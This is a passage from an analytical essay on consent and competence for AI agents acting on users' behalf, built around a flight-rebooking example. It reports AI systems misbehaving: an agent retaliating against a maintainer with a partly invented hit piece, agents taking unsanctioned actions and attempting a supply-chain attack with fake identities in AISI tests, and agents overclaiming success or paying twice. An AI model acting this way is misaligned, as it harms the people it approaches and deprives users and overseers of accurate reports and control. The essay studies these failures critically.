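The point about identification is strong, because a site that cannot tell a customer's agent from the customer may also struggle to tell either from a thief with a stolen password. The point about personalisation is weaker, because Amazon may decide what its pages show but has no right to make shoppers look at them. Perplexity made this point more bluntly in a statement reported in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, saying that agents "don't have eyeballs" for the advertising Amazon bombards its users with.

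The comparison with delivery apps only partly fits. A delivery company lists a restaurant's menu in its own app, while a personal agent is more like a friend someone sends to the store. Muse is somewhere in between, since one company runs it for many customers.

**The case for delegation.** *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* proposes three principles. Under the delegation principle, platforms should by default not block a user's authenticated agent, because the agent only exercises an entitlement its user already has. Under the transparency principle, platforms should disclose how they treat agents, and agents should disclose their purpose and whom they act for. Under the principle of proportional restriction, a platform may restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, and only by the least restrictive means available.

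The paper argues that rules made for older bots do not suit these agents. Most older bots did things no single user could do, such as copying a competitor's prices in bulk, often for a company's profit. A personal agent can keep to what its user could do by hand. It could compare prices, challenge unfair charges and give ordinary people some of the help that the rich get from brokers and assistants. The paper concedes that agents can also operate on a superhuman scale, so its argument covers only agents whose developers have restrained them.

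*Delegation Rights* requires separate permission for each task and revocation that actually stops the agent. These conditions matter to platforms as well as users, because a login that works for everything and never expires is the kind most likely to worry a security team.

Neither company does well when judged by the three principles. If Amazon's allegations are right, Comet wasn't transparent. Amazon's rule keeps every agent out of every logged-in page, even an honest agent that is only reordering printer ink, and this doesn't seem to be the least restrictive way to prevent fraud.

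Courts have viewed an agent on a website either as a separate visitor or as an extension of the user. A separate visitor needs the website's permission as well as the user's. If the agent is an extension of the user, her permission to enter the site covers it, much as it covers her browser.

The separate-visitor view draws on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users willingly shared their passwords. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) adds that the ruling treats continued access after a formal demand to stop as unauthorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking.

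In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney applied this to Comet and granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (MediaPost, *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*). The appeals court put the ban on hold before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

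On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction and adopted something close to the extension view. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains that the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon, while the assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court held that the user "accesses" Amazon under the CFAA, because the statute applies to persons and the assistant is a tool. It also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

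The ruling is narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes it but quotes the judges' statement that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open other claims, including tort claims, and noted that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. Commenting on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman points out that if the user is the one who enters the site, a website that objects may take action against the user. He also expects courts to examine how much a provider helps, and to hold it responsible once its help exceeds a limit that nobody has yet defined.

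He sees no easy answer on policy either. People would face legal risk in everyday browsing if every website could set binding barriers in its terms. But Amazon made its wishes entirely clear, and site operators need some power to keep out hostile traffic, even though they will claim more than they need.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. In it, Constantin reports, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of having misled the appeals court.

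At a hearing on 20 November, the judge suggested that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December she had dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling depended on the route between the user's browser and Amazon, so a court could rule differently on an assistant that uses a different route on a phone. No court has yet given a final judgment on the merits.

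Alice's airline also bans automated access. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning would help defend her agent against a hacking charge if the agent works through her own browser, but she may still have promised the airline not to use an agent, and the airline could close her account. The agent should tell her about the ban before starting. It should not disguise itself as a person to get around a block, even if Alice asks it to, because that would deprive the airline of the chance to refuse. It can still find the new flight, work out the fee and leave the last clicks on the airline's site to her.

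## The ability to refuse

An airline that objects to AI agents can block them, but Ben can refuse only by replying to the agent's message. His ability to refuse therefore depends on how the agent asks and what it does with his answer.

### What a person needs in order to say no

Ben first has to know that someone is asking him something. If the agent sends him a new itinerary with "let us know if this doesn't suit you" at the bottom, he may file it without noticing the question. He also has to know who is asking and for whom. He might change his plans for Alice but refuse to make the same change so that the airline could resell his seat.

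Ben then needs to understand what would happen if he agreed or refused. Requests tend to describe the results of agreeing in detail and leave out what happens after a refusal. Ben can't judge whether to refuse unless the agent tells him that, if he does, he would keep his old seat and Alice would travel without him.

How much time he needs depends on the decision. He can choose between two seats in a minute, but he may have to speak to his employer before he agrees to come home on a different day. If the fare really goes up at six, the agent should tell him so, but it should not invent a deadline to hurry him.

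It is less clear how good someone's alternative to saying yes has to be. Singh asks whether consent from someone desperate is right. A patient whose only alternative is death can still consent to an operation, so a terrible alternative doesn't always invalidate consent. It seems to matter more whether the person asking caused the desperation or is exploiting it. If Alice's agent gave up Ben's old seat before offering him the new flight, he would probably accept, but the agent could not rely on his answer.

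Refusing must also carry no penalty. Travelling alone is not a penalty for Ben, because he would also travel alone if Alice moved her own flight without asking him. A threat to tell his employer that he is looking for another job is a penalty, because it leaves him worse off than if nobody had asked. This comparison must include what Ben is already owed. If Alice owes him 100 euros and offers to repay him only if he agrees, she is penalising a refusal, even if she had not planned to pay him this week.

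Persistence is a bigger problem with AI agents than with human requesters. An agent can ask again every hour with almost no effort from its user, and someone who has to refuse twelve polite messages may give in just to stop them. A refusal should therefore stand until something relevant changes, such as the fee.

### Whether a yes counts if no was impossible

The case for requiring the ability to refuse starts from the purpose of consent, which is to give people control over what others may do with what is theirs. Someone who cannot refuse lacks that control, because the other person will go ahead whatever the answer is. On this argument, agreement from someone who could not have refused does not give the other person permission.

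A good objection is modelled on an argument by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), he attacked a similar principle about blame, that people are responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. In his best-known example, a man named Black wants Jones to do something and will force him if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones does it for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have avoided the act, yet he seems fully responsible for it.

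Something similar can happen with consent. Suppose Alice tells her agent to ask Ben, out of politeness, whether it may move his seat to a later flight, but to move it whatever he answers. Ben wants a later flight anyway and, unaware of her instruction, writes back "Yes please!" A refusal would not have stopped the move, but he understood the question and nobody pressured him. It would be odd for him to complain afterwards that the agent had moved his seat without his consent.

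One reply is that Ben could have refused. If he had written "no", the agent would have wronged him by moving the seat. Alice's instruction took away his power to keep the seat but not his power to withhold permission, which is the only one of the two that consent requires. Critics of Frankfurt's examples also look for some small alternative that remained open to Jones, which the philosopher John Martin Fischer calls a "flicker of freedom". Jones's alternative can be very slight, perhaps no more than the first sign of a different decision. Ben's is more substantial, because a refusal would have left the agent's duty to him in place.

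This reply doesn't work against a stricter version of the case. Suppose that if Ben had refused, the agent would have sent him more and more manipulative messages, and he would certainly have given in. Instead, he says yes to the first message, which is honest. He could not have kept refusing, but his yes still looks genuine because the manipulation never happened. So the ability to refuse is probably not necessary for every valid yes.

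Another reply is that Alice disrespected Ben by being prepared to treat his seat as her own, even though he happened to agree. Because she would have ignored his decision, Renzo would call his consent defective, and she might owe him an explanation. This fits how people would probably react, since Ben might well be annoyed if he found out, but less so than if the agent had moved his seat against his will.

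The objection succeeds for Ben because, by stipulation, he was glad and knew nothing of the instruction. An agent usually can't know these things about a person, since a glad yes can look the same as a resigned one from someone who suspects the answer doesn't matter. An agent also asks many people, and if it would override every refusal, it will wrong everyone who doesn't agree.

An agent should treat a person's "yes" as permission only if it would have respected a "no". Developers can test this before release by having people answer "no" and checking whether the agent stops. If the agent cannot honour a refusal, it should tell people what will happen instead of pretending to ask.

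### People whom agents approach

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used charting library for the Python programming language. Maintainers decide which proposed changes enter a project's code. In February 2026, he declined a change proposed by an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, a platform for autonomous agents.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he refused the agent's contribution because Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and because he had set this task aside for beginners. The quality of the code had little to do with his decision. He had spent longer describing the problem and measuring the possible speed gain than he would have needed to fix it himself, because he wanted a newcomer to learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be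 worth having.

The agent responded with a hostile blog post about Shambaugh. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces the opening of his first account, in which he says the agent searched his past contributions and looked for personal information about him online. It presented invented details as fact and accused him of acting from ego and fear of competition. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the agent then linked to the post in the discussion of its code and told him to "Judge the code, not the coder". Shambaugh called this an AI's attempt to bully its way into software by attacking his reputation.

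He had most of what a person needs to refuse. He knew about the request, understood it, and could close it. But he didn't know whom the agent was acting for, and he was penalized for refusing. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where people linked directly to the agent's post and not to his account or the full discussion.

The post did not change his decision. It might have more effect on other maintainers, because anyone who has read about the case has a reason to hesitate before refusing an agent.

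The operator later came forward anonymously and said they had given the agent very little supervision. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the post or reading it before it appeared. The agent's personality file, which the operator published, included an instruction not to stand down when it was right.

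Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. These are one person's estimates, and nobody can verify the operator's statement. Whether anyone directed the post matters for blame, but Shambaugh faced the same consequences for refusing either way. An agent that asks strangers for things should accept their refusal. It can ask for a reason or use any appeal process the project offers, but general instructions to be persistent should not override the refusal.

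Another maintainer could not tell who was making a request. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in August 2026 that it had run a cyber security test 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that, in the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to solve its challenge with a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that others rely on. It proposed the code to an open-source project and created fake online identities to help get it approved. The maintainer refused the code.

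AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safety filters, so the 10 runs in 122 do not indicate how often ordinary products do this. AISI had not told the agents to deceive anyone. Willison quotes AISI's technical paper, which describes the attempts as unsuccessful and leaves open how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

If the maintainer had accepted the code, their consent would not have been valid, because the agent had hidden the code's purpose and fake identities would have helped persuade them. Fake identities can also make refusing feel unreasonable, because several independent people may seem to want the same thing. The maintainer's refusal prevented the harm, but a system that depends on every maintainer noticing the deception is fragile.

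### When persuasion goes too far

An agent can also get someone to agree by arguing well, without threats or false names. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

This alone doesn't show that the donors acted involuntarily. People change their minds for good reasons, and a charity that explains its work better will presumably raise more. If Alice's agent tells Ben about a strike on his original travel date, he may agree at once, and his consent is better because it is informed.

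Consent is clearly not voluntary when an agent gets it through lies or threats. An agent that waits until Ben is exhausted and sends its request at midnight could also fail Singh's attention criterion, even if everything in the request is true.

Cases are harder when the agent selects which true things to say. Suppose it has read years of Ben's emails, which show that he feels guilty about a trip he once cancelled. It has a dozen true reasons for moving the flight and opens with "Alice was so disappointed last time." This is true but irrelevant to whether the new date suits him. A human friend might say the same thing, but would be less able to test which of a thousand phrasings works best.

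One possible test is whether Ben would still stand by his answer if he learned how the agent had chosen its words. He would probably not mind that it had mentioned the strike because he dislikes delays, but he might mind a great deal that it had used guilt. The test is imperfect because people can resent fair arguments, and an agent cannot easily run it in advance. But it focuses on the agent's method, whereas a rule based on success rates would penalise an agent for having a good case.

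When an agent needs someone's permission, it is safer to keep persuasion to a minimum. The agent can state the request, the main consequences of each answer and any facts the person would want to know. If Ben refuses because of the fee, the agent can propose a lower one, since that is a new offer, but it should not resend the same offer with a more persuasive opening. If Alice wants to plead with Ben, she can do it herself, so that he at least knows whose feelings are involved.

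### Users who approve an agent's steps

Alice may also have to refuse her own agent, for instance when it asks her to confirm a payment. The best data on such approvals come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask its user before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

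Most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The later post therefore reports an experiment in which every participant encountered a dangerous command. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a special test environment. They knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

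Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier in its "auto mode", a model that decides whether an action may go ahead without asking the user. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. It stopped 800 commands that testers had approved and let through six that testers had blocked, which leaves 110 that both missed.

The testers also got worse over time, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline suggests fatigue, but fatigue doesn't explain why they blocked so few at the start. People who reviewed every action in Yan's experiment did far better, but they saw only 18 everyday actions. A shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) is much harder to interpret, so many of the testers may not have understood what they were approving.

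The experiment has other limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user would, but knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. The post doesn't list the commands or report how often the testers and the classifier blocked harmless ones in the study.

Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default on several of its plans, and it sells a product that is more useful when it can run for hours without interruption. Anthropic reports in the same announcement that auto mode users on its business plans ship about 25% more code changes. Its comparison of real sessions also favours auto mode. Among sessions its safety pipeline had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly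 requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the sessions.

Anthropic was more cautious in an earlier post. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, the classifier missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode may be worse for someone who carefully reviews every action.

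### How practitioners describe their own approvals

Anthropic's figures show what people clicked but little about why. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents, then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading everything defeats the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said they had three hours to deliver a piece of work and didn't read any of the requests.

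About three quarters of participants said they look more closely at an agent's requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Yet most testers in the experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. The two groups differ, and people may recognise risky requests less often than they think. Salerno and colleagues relied on self-reports and recruited participants through professional contacts and social media, so their sample may overrepresent people with strong views on permissions.

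They conclude that a system that learns from past choices should not take a user's forty clicks on "allow" as a wish to allow the forty-first request, because the user may have been tired or in a hurry. For the same reason, Alice's habit of approving small charges is poor evidence that she would approve this one.

One interview participant refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on with the work. He felt that it had worked around his refusals, though he could not tell whether its new approach respected them. Agents are often designed to look for another way to do a task after a refusal, and this can be what the user wants. Salerno and colleagues point out that "don't read my passwords file" differs from "don't do anything that needs my password", and they want permission systems to let users express either one.

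In Alice's case, "no" to a 180-euro payment could mean that the fee is too high, that she wants to use a different card, or that she no longer wants to move the flight. An agent that responds by finding a 170-euro fare may have solved the problem or ignored her refusal, so it should ask which she meant before it spends anything.

### Fewer questions, or a classifier

If people approve nearly everything, it seems natural to ask them less often and only about decisions that matter. One of Anthropic's figures supports this. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes what the agent will do, in terms the user cares about, before it has done any of it. But rejecting a plan is also the ordinary way to ask for a better one, so the higher rate may reflect dissatisfaction with the plan more than closer attention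 to its risks.

Asking at the right point may matter as much as asking less often. Salerno and colleagues cite work by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps, not just the final result, since an early error can spoil everything that follows. For Alice's flight, a good point is after the agent has found the seat and the fee but before it gives up the old booking, when she has the facts she needs and still has a real choice.

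Asking users fewer questions doesn't guarantee better answers, as Yan's results for standing rules show. The questions also have to be easier to understand. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts show whether and how the user can undo an action. Alice learns more about what she would be refusing from "Pay 180 euros and give up your current seats, which you cannot get back" than from "Allow payment tool?"

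A classifier can stop many dangerous actions that a tired user would approve, and on the available evidence it does this well in coding. But the user doesn't choose each action it allows, because she has decided in advance to let a model judge which actions fall within her instructions. This can be a sensible decision, much like trusting an experienced assistant, provided she knows she has made it and can still reverse it.

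Defaults weaken the ability to refuse, because many people never change them. Anthropic lets users choose another mode, and the system returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude either looks for a safer approach or asks the user. A question about an action that already looks risky is a better use of the user's attention than the hundredth question about a harmless one.

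An agent can combine the two approaches by letting a classifier handle routine actions and catch obvious dangers, and asking the user about the few choices that depend on what she wants. The classifier was better at recognising danger than at working out what the user had agreed to, which suggests that the agent should ask when her consent is unclear. Being able to spot dangerous commands doesn't help a classifier determine whether Alice wants to pay 180 euros, for example.

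In an October 2026 update to the same post, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several plans. The post's evidence comes only from Claude Code, where a typical mistake damages files or servers. A general assistant also writes to people and changes their plans. Even if it no longer asks Alice about every step, it still has to ask Ben about his seat.

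## Capability: whether the agent can do what it was asked

Suppose Alice has approved the 180 euros and Ben has freely agreed to the new date. The agent still needs the competence to use the airline's rebooking page, pick the right day and notice if the payment goes wrong. An agent can be capable in other senses of the word "capability" and still be unable to do the job.

### Access, tokens and legal capacity

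An agent with Alice's login has access to the rebooking page, but it lacks competence if it reads "4/9" as 9 April when the airline means 4 September. Another agent might be able to use the page perfectly but lack access because it has no login.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) cites preliminary evidence that agents overestimate their ability to solve a task simply because they have tools available. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), agents often carried on with tasks when critical tools were missing, and sometimes even produced the right output. The researchers checked 100 of these cases by hand, and in 91 the agent had answered without calling any required tool. They suspect that models had memorised answers from public benchmarks, which wouldn't be possible for a current fact such as whether Alice's seat has moved.

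In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable token that combines a reference to a resource with the right to use it. Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy relies on such tokens. An agent could hold a token for one date change on Alice's ticket and still choose the wrong date. An agent that finds Alice's browser logged in has access without such a token.

Legal capacity is the power to do things that bind in law, such as making a contract. A fifteen-year-old who is good with airline websites may be more competent than Alice at changing a flight, but many legal systems would let him escape a contract he made for himself. Software has no legal capacity, though it may work the website well and bind Alice by doing so. (The mental capacity that valid consent requires is different again, and concerns whether Ben is fit to decide.)

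### From competence to authority

It is natural to think of competence as a matter of quality, so that an incompetent agent gives Alice poor service but still acts with her authority. There is an argument that it matters more than that:

1. People who consent to an act consent to its being done properly.
2. An agent that cannot do the act properly, or cannot tell whether it has, does something else.
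3. Consent to one act does not cover a different one.
4. So the consent does not cover what the agent does.

The third premise is the safest. Ben's yes to Saturday is no permission for Sunday.

The first premise is roughly right, but "properly" cannot mean "successfully". People seem to consent to an attempt by someone with a certain level of skill. A patient who consents to an operation knows that it may fail, and a skilled surgeon whose operation fails has not gone beyond that consent. But if the "surgeon" is an impostor, the patient never agreed to what happened, even if the wound heals. This skill requirement is more lenient than the feasibility requirement of Apeiron and colleagues, under which the receiver must be able to reach the stated goal.

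The second premise is too strong. An agent that takes forty minutes to make a five-minute change has still done Alice's errand, though badly. One that pays twice has done the errand and also something she never approved. An agent that cannot read the airline's dates may pick Saturday by luck, in which case it has done exactly what Ben agreed to. He can complain that it risked his seat, but he can hardly say he didn't consent to Saturday.

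Agency law offers a better argument for the conclusion, because a delegate's actual authority depends on what he reasonably believes the principal wants. Suppose a human assistant pays the airline, sees an error message and pays again. If he had good reason to think the first payment had failed, he could reasonably believe that Alice wanted a second attempt. That belief would be unreasonable if the message was unclear and he could have checked the booking. Whether a belief is reasonable depends on what a competent person would have checked, so a well-meaning delegate can exceed his authority through incompetence. That doesn't cancel his authority for everything else he does.

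The first premise should be that people consent to an act done with the skill they have been led to expect. This wording answers the objection that people knowingly hire novices. Patients at dental schools, for example, let students treat their teeth, often at a lower price. The students have permission because the patients know who is treating them, and so have consented to treatment by a student and to the extra risk.

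This reply seems right, but it doesn't excuse every incompetent agent. Only the person who bears a risk can accept it, so Alice may try out an unproven agent on her own seat but not on Ben's. The disclosure also has to be specific enough to inform a decision. If Alice reads only "AI can make mistakes" under the chat window, she won't know that she may pay twice. A dental student knows roughly what she hasn't learned, and an instructor can see when she goes wrong, but an agent that misjudges its own ability can't disclose the risk accurately. If it also fails to notice its mistakes, Alice won't know when to step in. So the requirement that an agent be skilled is easier to waive than the requirement that it notice its failures.

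### Whether agents know their limits

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks. A second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success before, during or after the work. After reviewing the finished code, the GPT-5.2 Codex agents estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but 35% of attempts succeeded. For Gemini 3 Pro the figures were 77% and 22%, and for Claude Opus 4.5 they were 61% and 27%.

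For all three models, estimates made beforehand separated successes from failures slightly better than those made after seeing the finished work, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. When they told the reviewing agents to look for bugs, the share of failed tasks that got a confident prediction of success fell from 72% to 45%. But the instruction lowered the GPT model's confidence about equally for good and bad work, so it didn't help that model tell them apart.

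A second opinion from another company's model may not help much either. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

These models are older than the strongest ones in BACKDROP, so the exact gaps may have changed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) also found that every model tested was overconfident, though most could predict their successes better than chance. The models chose which tasks to attempt roughly rationally given their own estimates, but they took on too much because they overestimated their chances. This suggests that telling an agent to be careful won't achieve much if it expects to succeed.

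Training can improve the estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), researchers rewarded an agent for stating a confidence that matched the outcome. It learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. The evidence comes mainly from small models in two text-based environments. An agent trained like this might warn Alice that it is bad at rebooking pages, but it would still have to check whether today's attempt worked.

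### Matching the task to the agent

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a framework for deciding who should get a task, in which delegators and delegates can be people or AI systems. The delegator first describes the task, including how serious a failure would be, whether anyone could undo it, and how hard it is to check the result. It then looks for a delegate with matching abilities and states which certifications the delegate must show before getting the task. If nobody could check the result of some part, the delegator should split that part until each piece is checkable.

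The choice between an AI agent and a human depends partly on how much effort monitoring takes. Routine work is easy to monitor, so an AI agent may be the obvious choice. High-stakes work may need so much monitoring that delegating to a human takes less effort overall. Very short, predictable and unimportant tasks aren't worth any of this procedure.

Reversibility mostly determines what happens after a failure. If the failed step is reversible, the delegator can pass it to another agent automatically. If it is irreversible and the stakes are high, the delegator should stop the task or bring in a human. The framework also requires explicit confirmation before any irreversible action. Under these rules, Alice could let almost any agent search for flights, but she should confirm the payment that gives up her old seat.

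Tomašev and colleagues say that trust in a delegate should match its real ability, but current models tend to be overconfident even when wrong. Correcting this usually takes purpose-built technical solutions, they say. An agent may also be less likely to reject a request because models tend to please people and follow instructions. They add that a more capable agent may wrongly assume that the agent it delegates to can do the task.

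Overconfidence is also a problem for Tomašev and colleagues' own proposal, in which agents bid for tasks. The agent that most overrates itself will tend to make the most attractive bid. Certificates, reputations and financial bonds would counteract this, though they concede that an agent could build a reputation by accepting only easy tasks. The paper doesn't test the framework.

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, give reasons not to assign a job to an agent at all, including that nobody can verify the outcome and that the actions are irreversible or high-stakes. Applied strictly, these reasons would rule out changing Alice's flight. But they accept an agent that coordinates hospital discharges, where the stakes are higher, because it only drafts the instructions and a clinician signs off. Alice's agent could likewise prepare the change and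 wait for her approval.

They also require developers to set stop conditions in advance, such as a maximum number of attempts, a deadline or a level of uncertainty. Without them, nobody has decided when the agent should stop trying. Their scheme draws on advice from two practitioners and on worked examples, and they have not yet tested it on real systems.

### When a payment may or may not have gone through

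The fourth hazard in BACKDROP, the unclear error message, tests whether agents notice that they don't know something. The app returns the error when an agent first tries to make a change the task requires, such as a payment, and the wording is the same whether or not the change went through.

When an agent doesn't know whether a payment went through, repeating it at once is right if the first attempt failed, but the agent pays twice if it succeeded. Stopping to report the problem avoids a second payment but may leave the task undone. According to Lia and Dipta, the only policy that is right in both cases is to check the app's records before deciding.

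In one task, a user wanted to send $200 to each of eight coworkers. Claude Sonnet 5 got an error on the first payment, to Alex, although it had gone through. On one attempt, the model checked, found the payment and moved on to the other seven. On another, it started again from Alex without checking and paid him twice. This emptied the account, so the model charged the last payment to the user's card. The benchmark's checker passed both runs because it only tested whether each person had received a payment of $200.

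On average, the error made models fail 21.8% of the tasks they otherwise passed (95% interval 19.3 to 24.3). Weaker models failed a larger share, the opposite of the pattern for requests from outsiders. Of the runs in which the agent mishandled the error, 41.3% produced a duplicate effect. In another 51.2%, the agent retried without checking, and the app's design protected the user by refusing the repeat. Agents were no more careful with actions that moved money or credentials, mishandling about 54% of errors on those and 44% on reversible ones.

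The table gives percentages for seven of the models. The last two columns show how many of each model's failed runs ended with a claim of success.

| Model | Passed, no hazard | Passed, unclear error | Mishandled the error | False success, no hazard | False success, all hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96.6 | 96.2 | 11.8 | 62 | 82 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5 | 79.1 | 47.2 | 71 | 89 |
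| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.4 | 76.7 | 49.9 | 51 | 87 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.8 | 91.0 | 12.0 | 67 | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1 | 64.4 | 77.5 | 94 | 94 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 58.6 | 38.3 | 45.3 | 95 | 93 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 33.1 | 19.7 | 64.1 | 97 | 96 |

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra lost almost nothing, so agents can learn to handle this. But checking is harder outside the simulator. *RetryBench* (2026) points out that when an agent checks and finds no payment, the payment may have failed, still be running, or have gone through without showing up yet. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that checking before a retry led to far fewer duplicates, but the method fails when the check returns outdated information.

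An idempotency key, a label attached to a request, can make a retry safe by letting the service recognise the repeat and carry out the request only once. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) includes instructions for agents to reuse the same key when they retry, and to wait out a service's documented delay before concluding that something doesn't exist.

### What "Done" is worth

Averaged over the 16 models in BACKDROP, 81% of failed runs ended with a claim of success when there were no hazards, and 88% did when all four were present. Given the pass rates, and assuming agents also reported success whenever they succeeded, roughly 72% of success reports were true in the worlds without hazards and 34% in the worlds with all four. Lia and Dipta deliberately put every hazard in the second set of worlds, so the 34% figure is not an estimate for ordinary use.

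Many of these claims were probably mistakes. An agent that set the password Michael asked for may well have judged the task finished. Some of the per-model figures are also based on few cases. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, failed only about 21 of its clean runs.

Still, an agent often has the evidence it needs to report its own actions accurately. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes overclaiming from hallucination because an overclaim contradicts records of the agent's own actions that are already in its context. The paper also quotes Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Alice's agent could pass on a false report from its payment helper in this way.

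Other false reports are based on real evidence that supports a different claim. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". In this study, 69.3% of the misleading claims overstated what the work had achieved.

Stricter reporting rules may help. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 tasks in which a required tool had failed. Under a policy that tied claims to evidence, the models made far fewer false reports, and their responses mostly remained useful. Newer models may also be better at admitting failure. On the robot tasks in *CodeActionBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly reported 14 of its 20 failures, while two systems using Claude Opus reported 14 of 38 and 12 of 41. Some of the unreported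 failures were runs that hit a time or tool limit before the agent could report them.

### A flight change that may have been charged twice

Suppose Alice's agent submits the 180-euro payment and gets an error page. It submits the payment again, and this time the airline confirms the new date. Alice has her flight, but she may have paid twice, for a total of 360 euros.

She approved one change and one fee. The error page didn't show that the first payment had failed, and the agent could have opened the booking to check. If both payments went through, the second was outside the agent's authority, even though it was trying to carry out her instruction.

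Before paying, the agent needs to make sure it can see the booking and, ideally, the card's transactions. It should also use an idempotency key if the airline's system accepts one. If it can't find out whether a payment worked, it should decline to pay, but it can still fill in the form and leave Alice to submit it.

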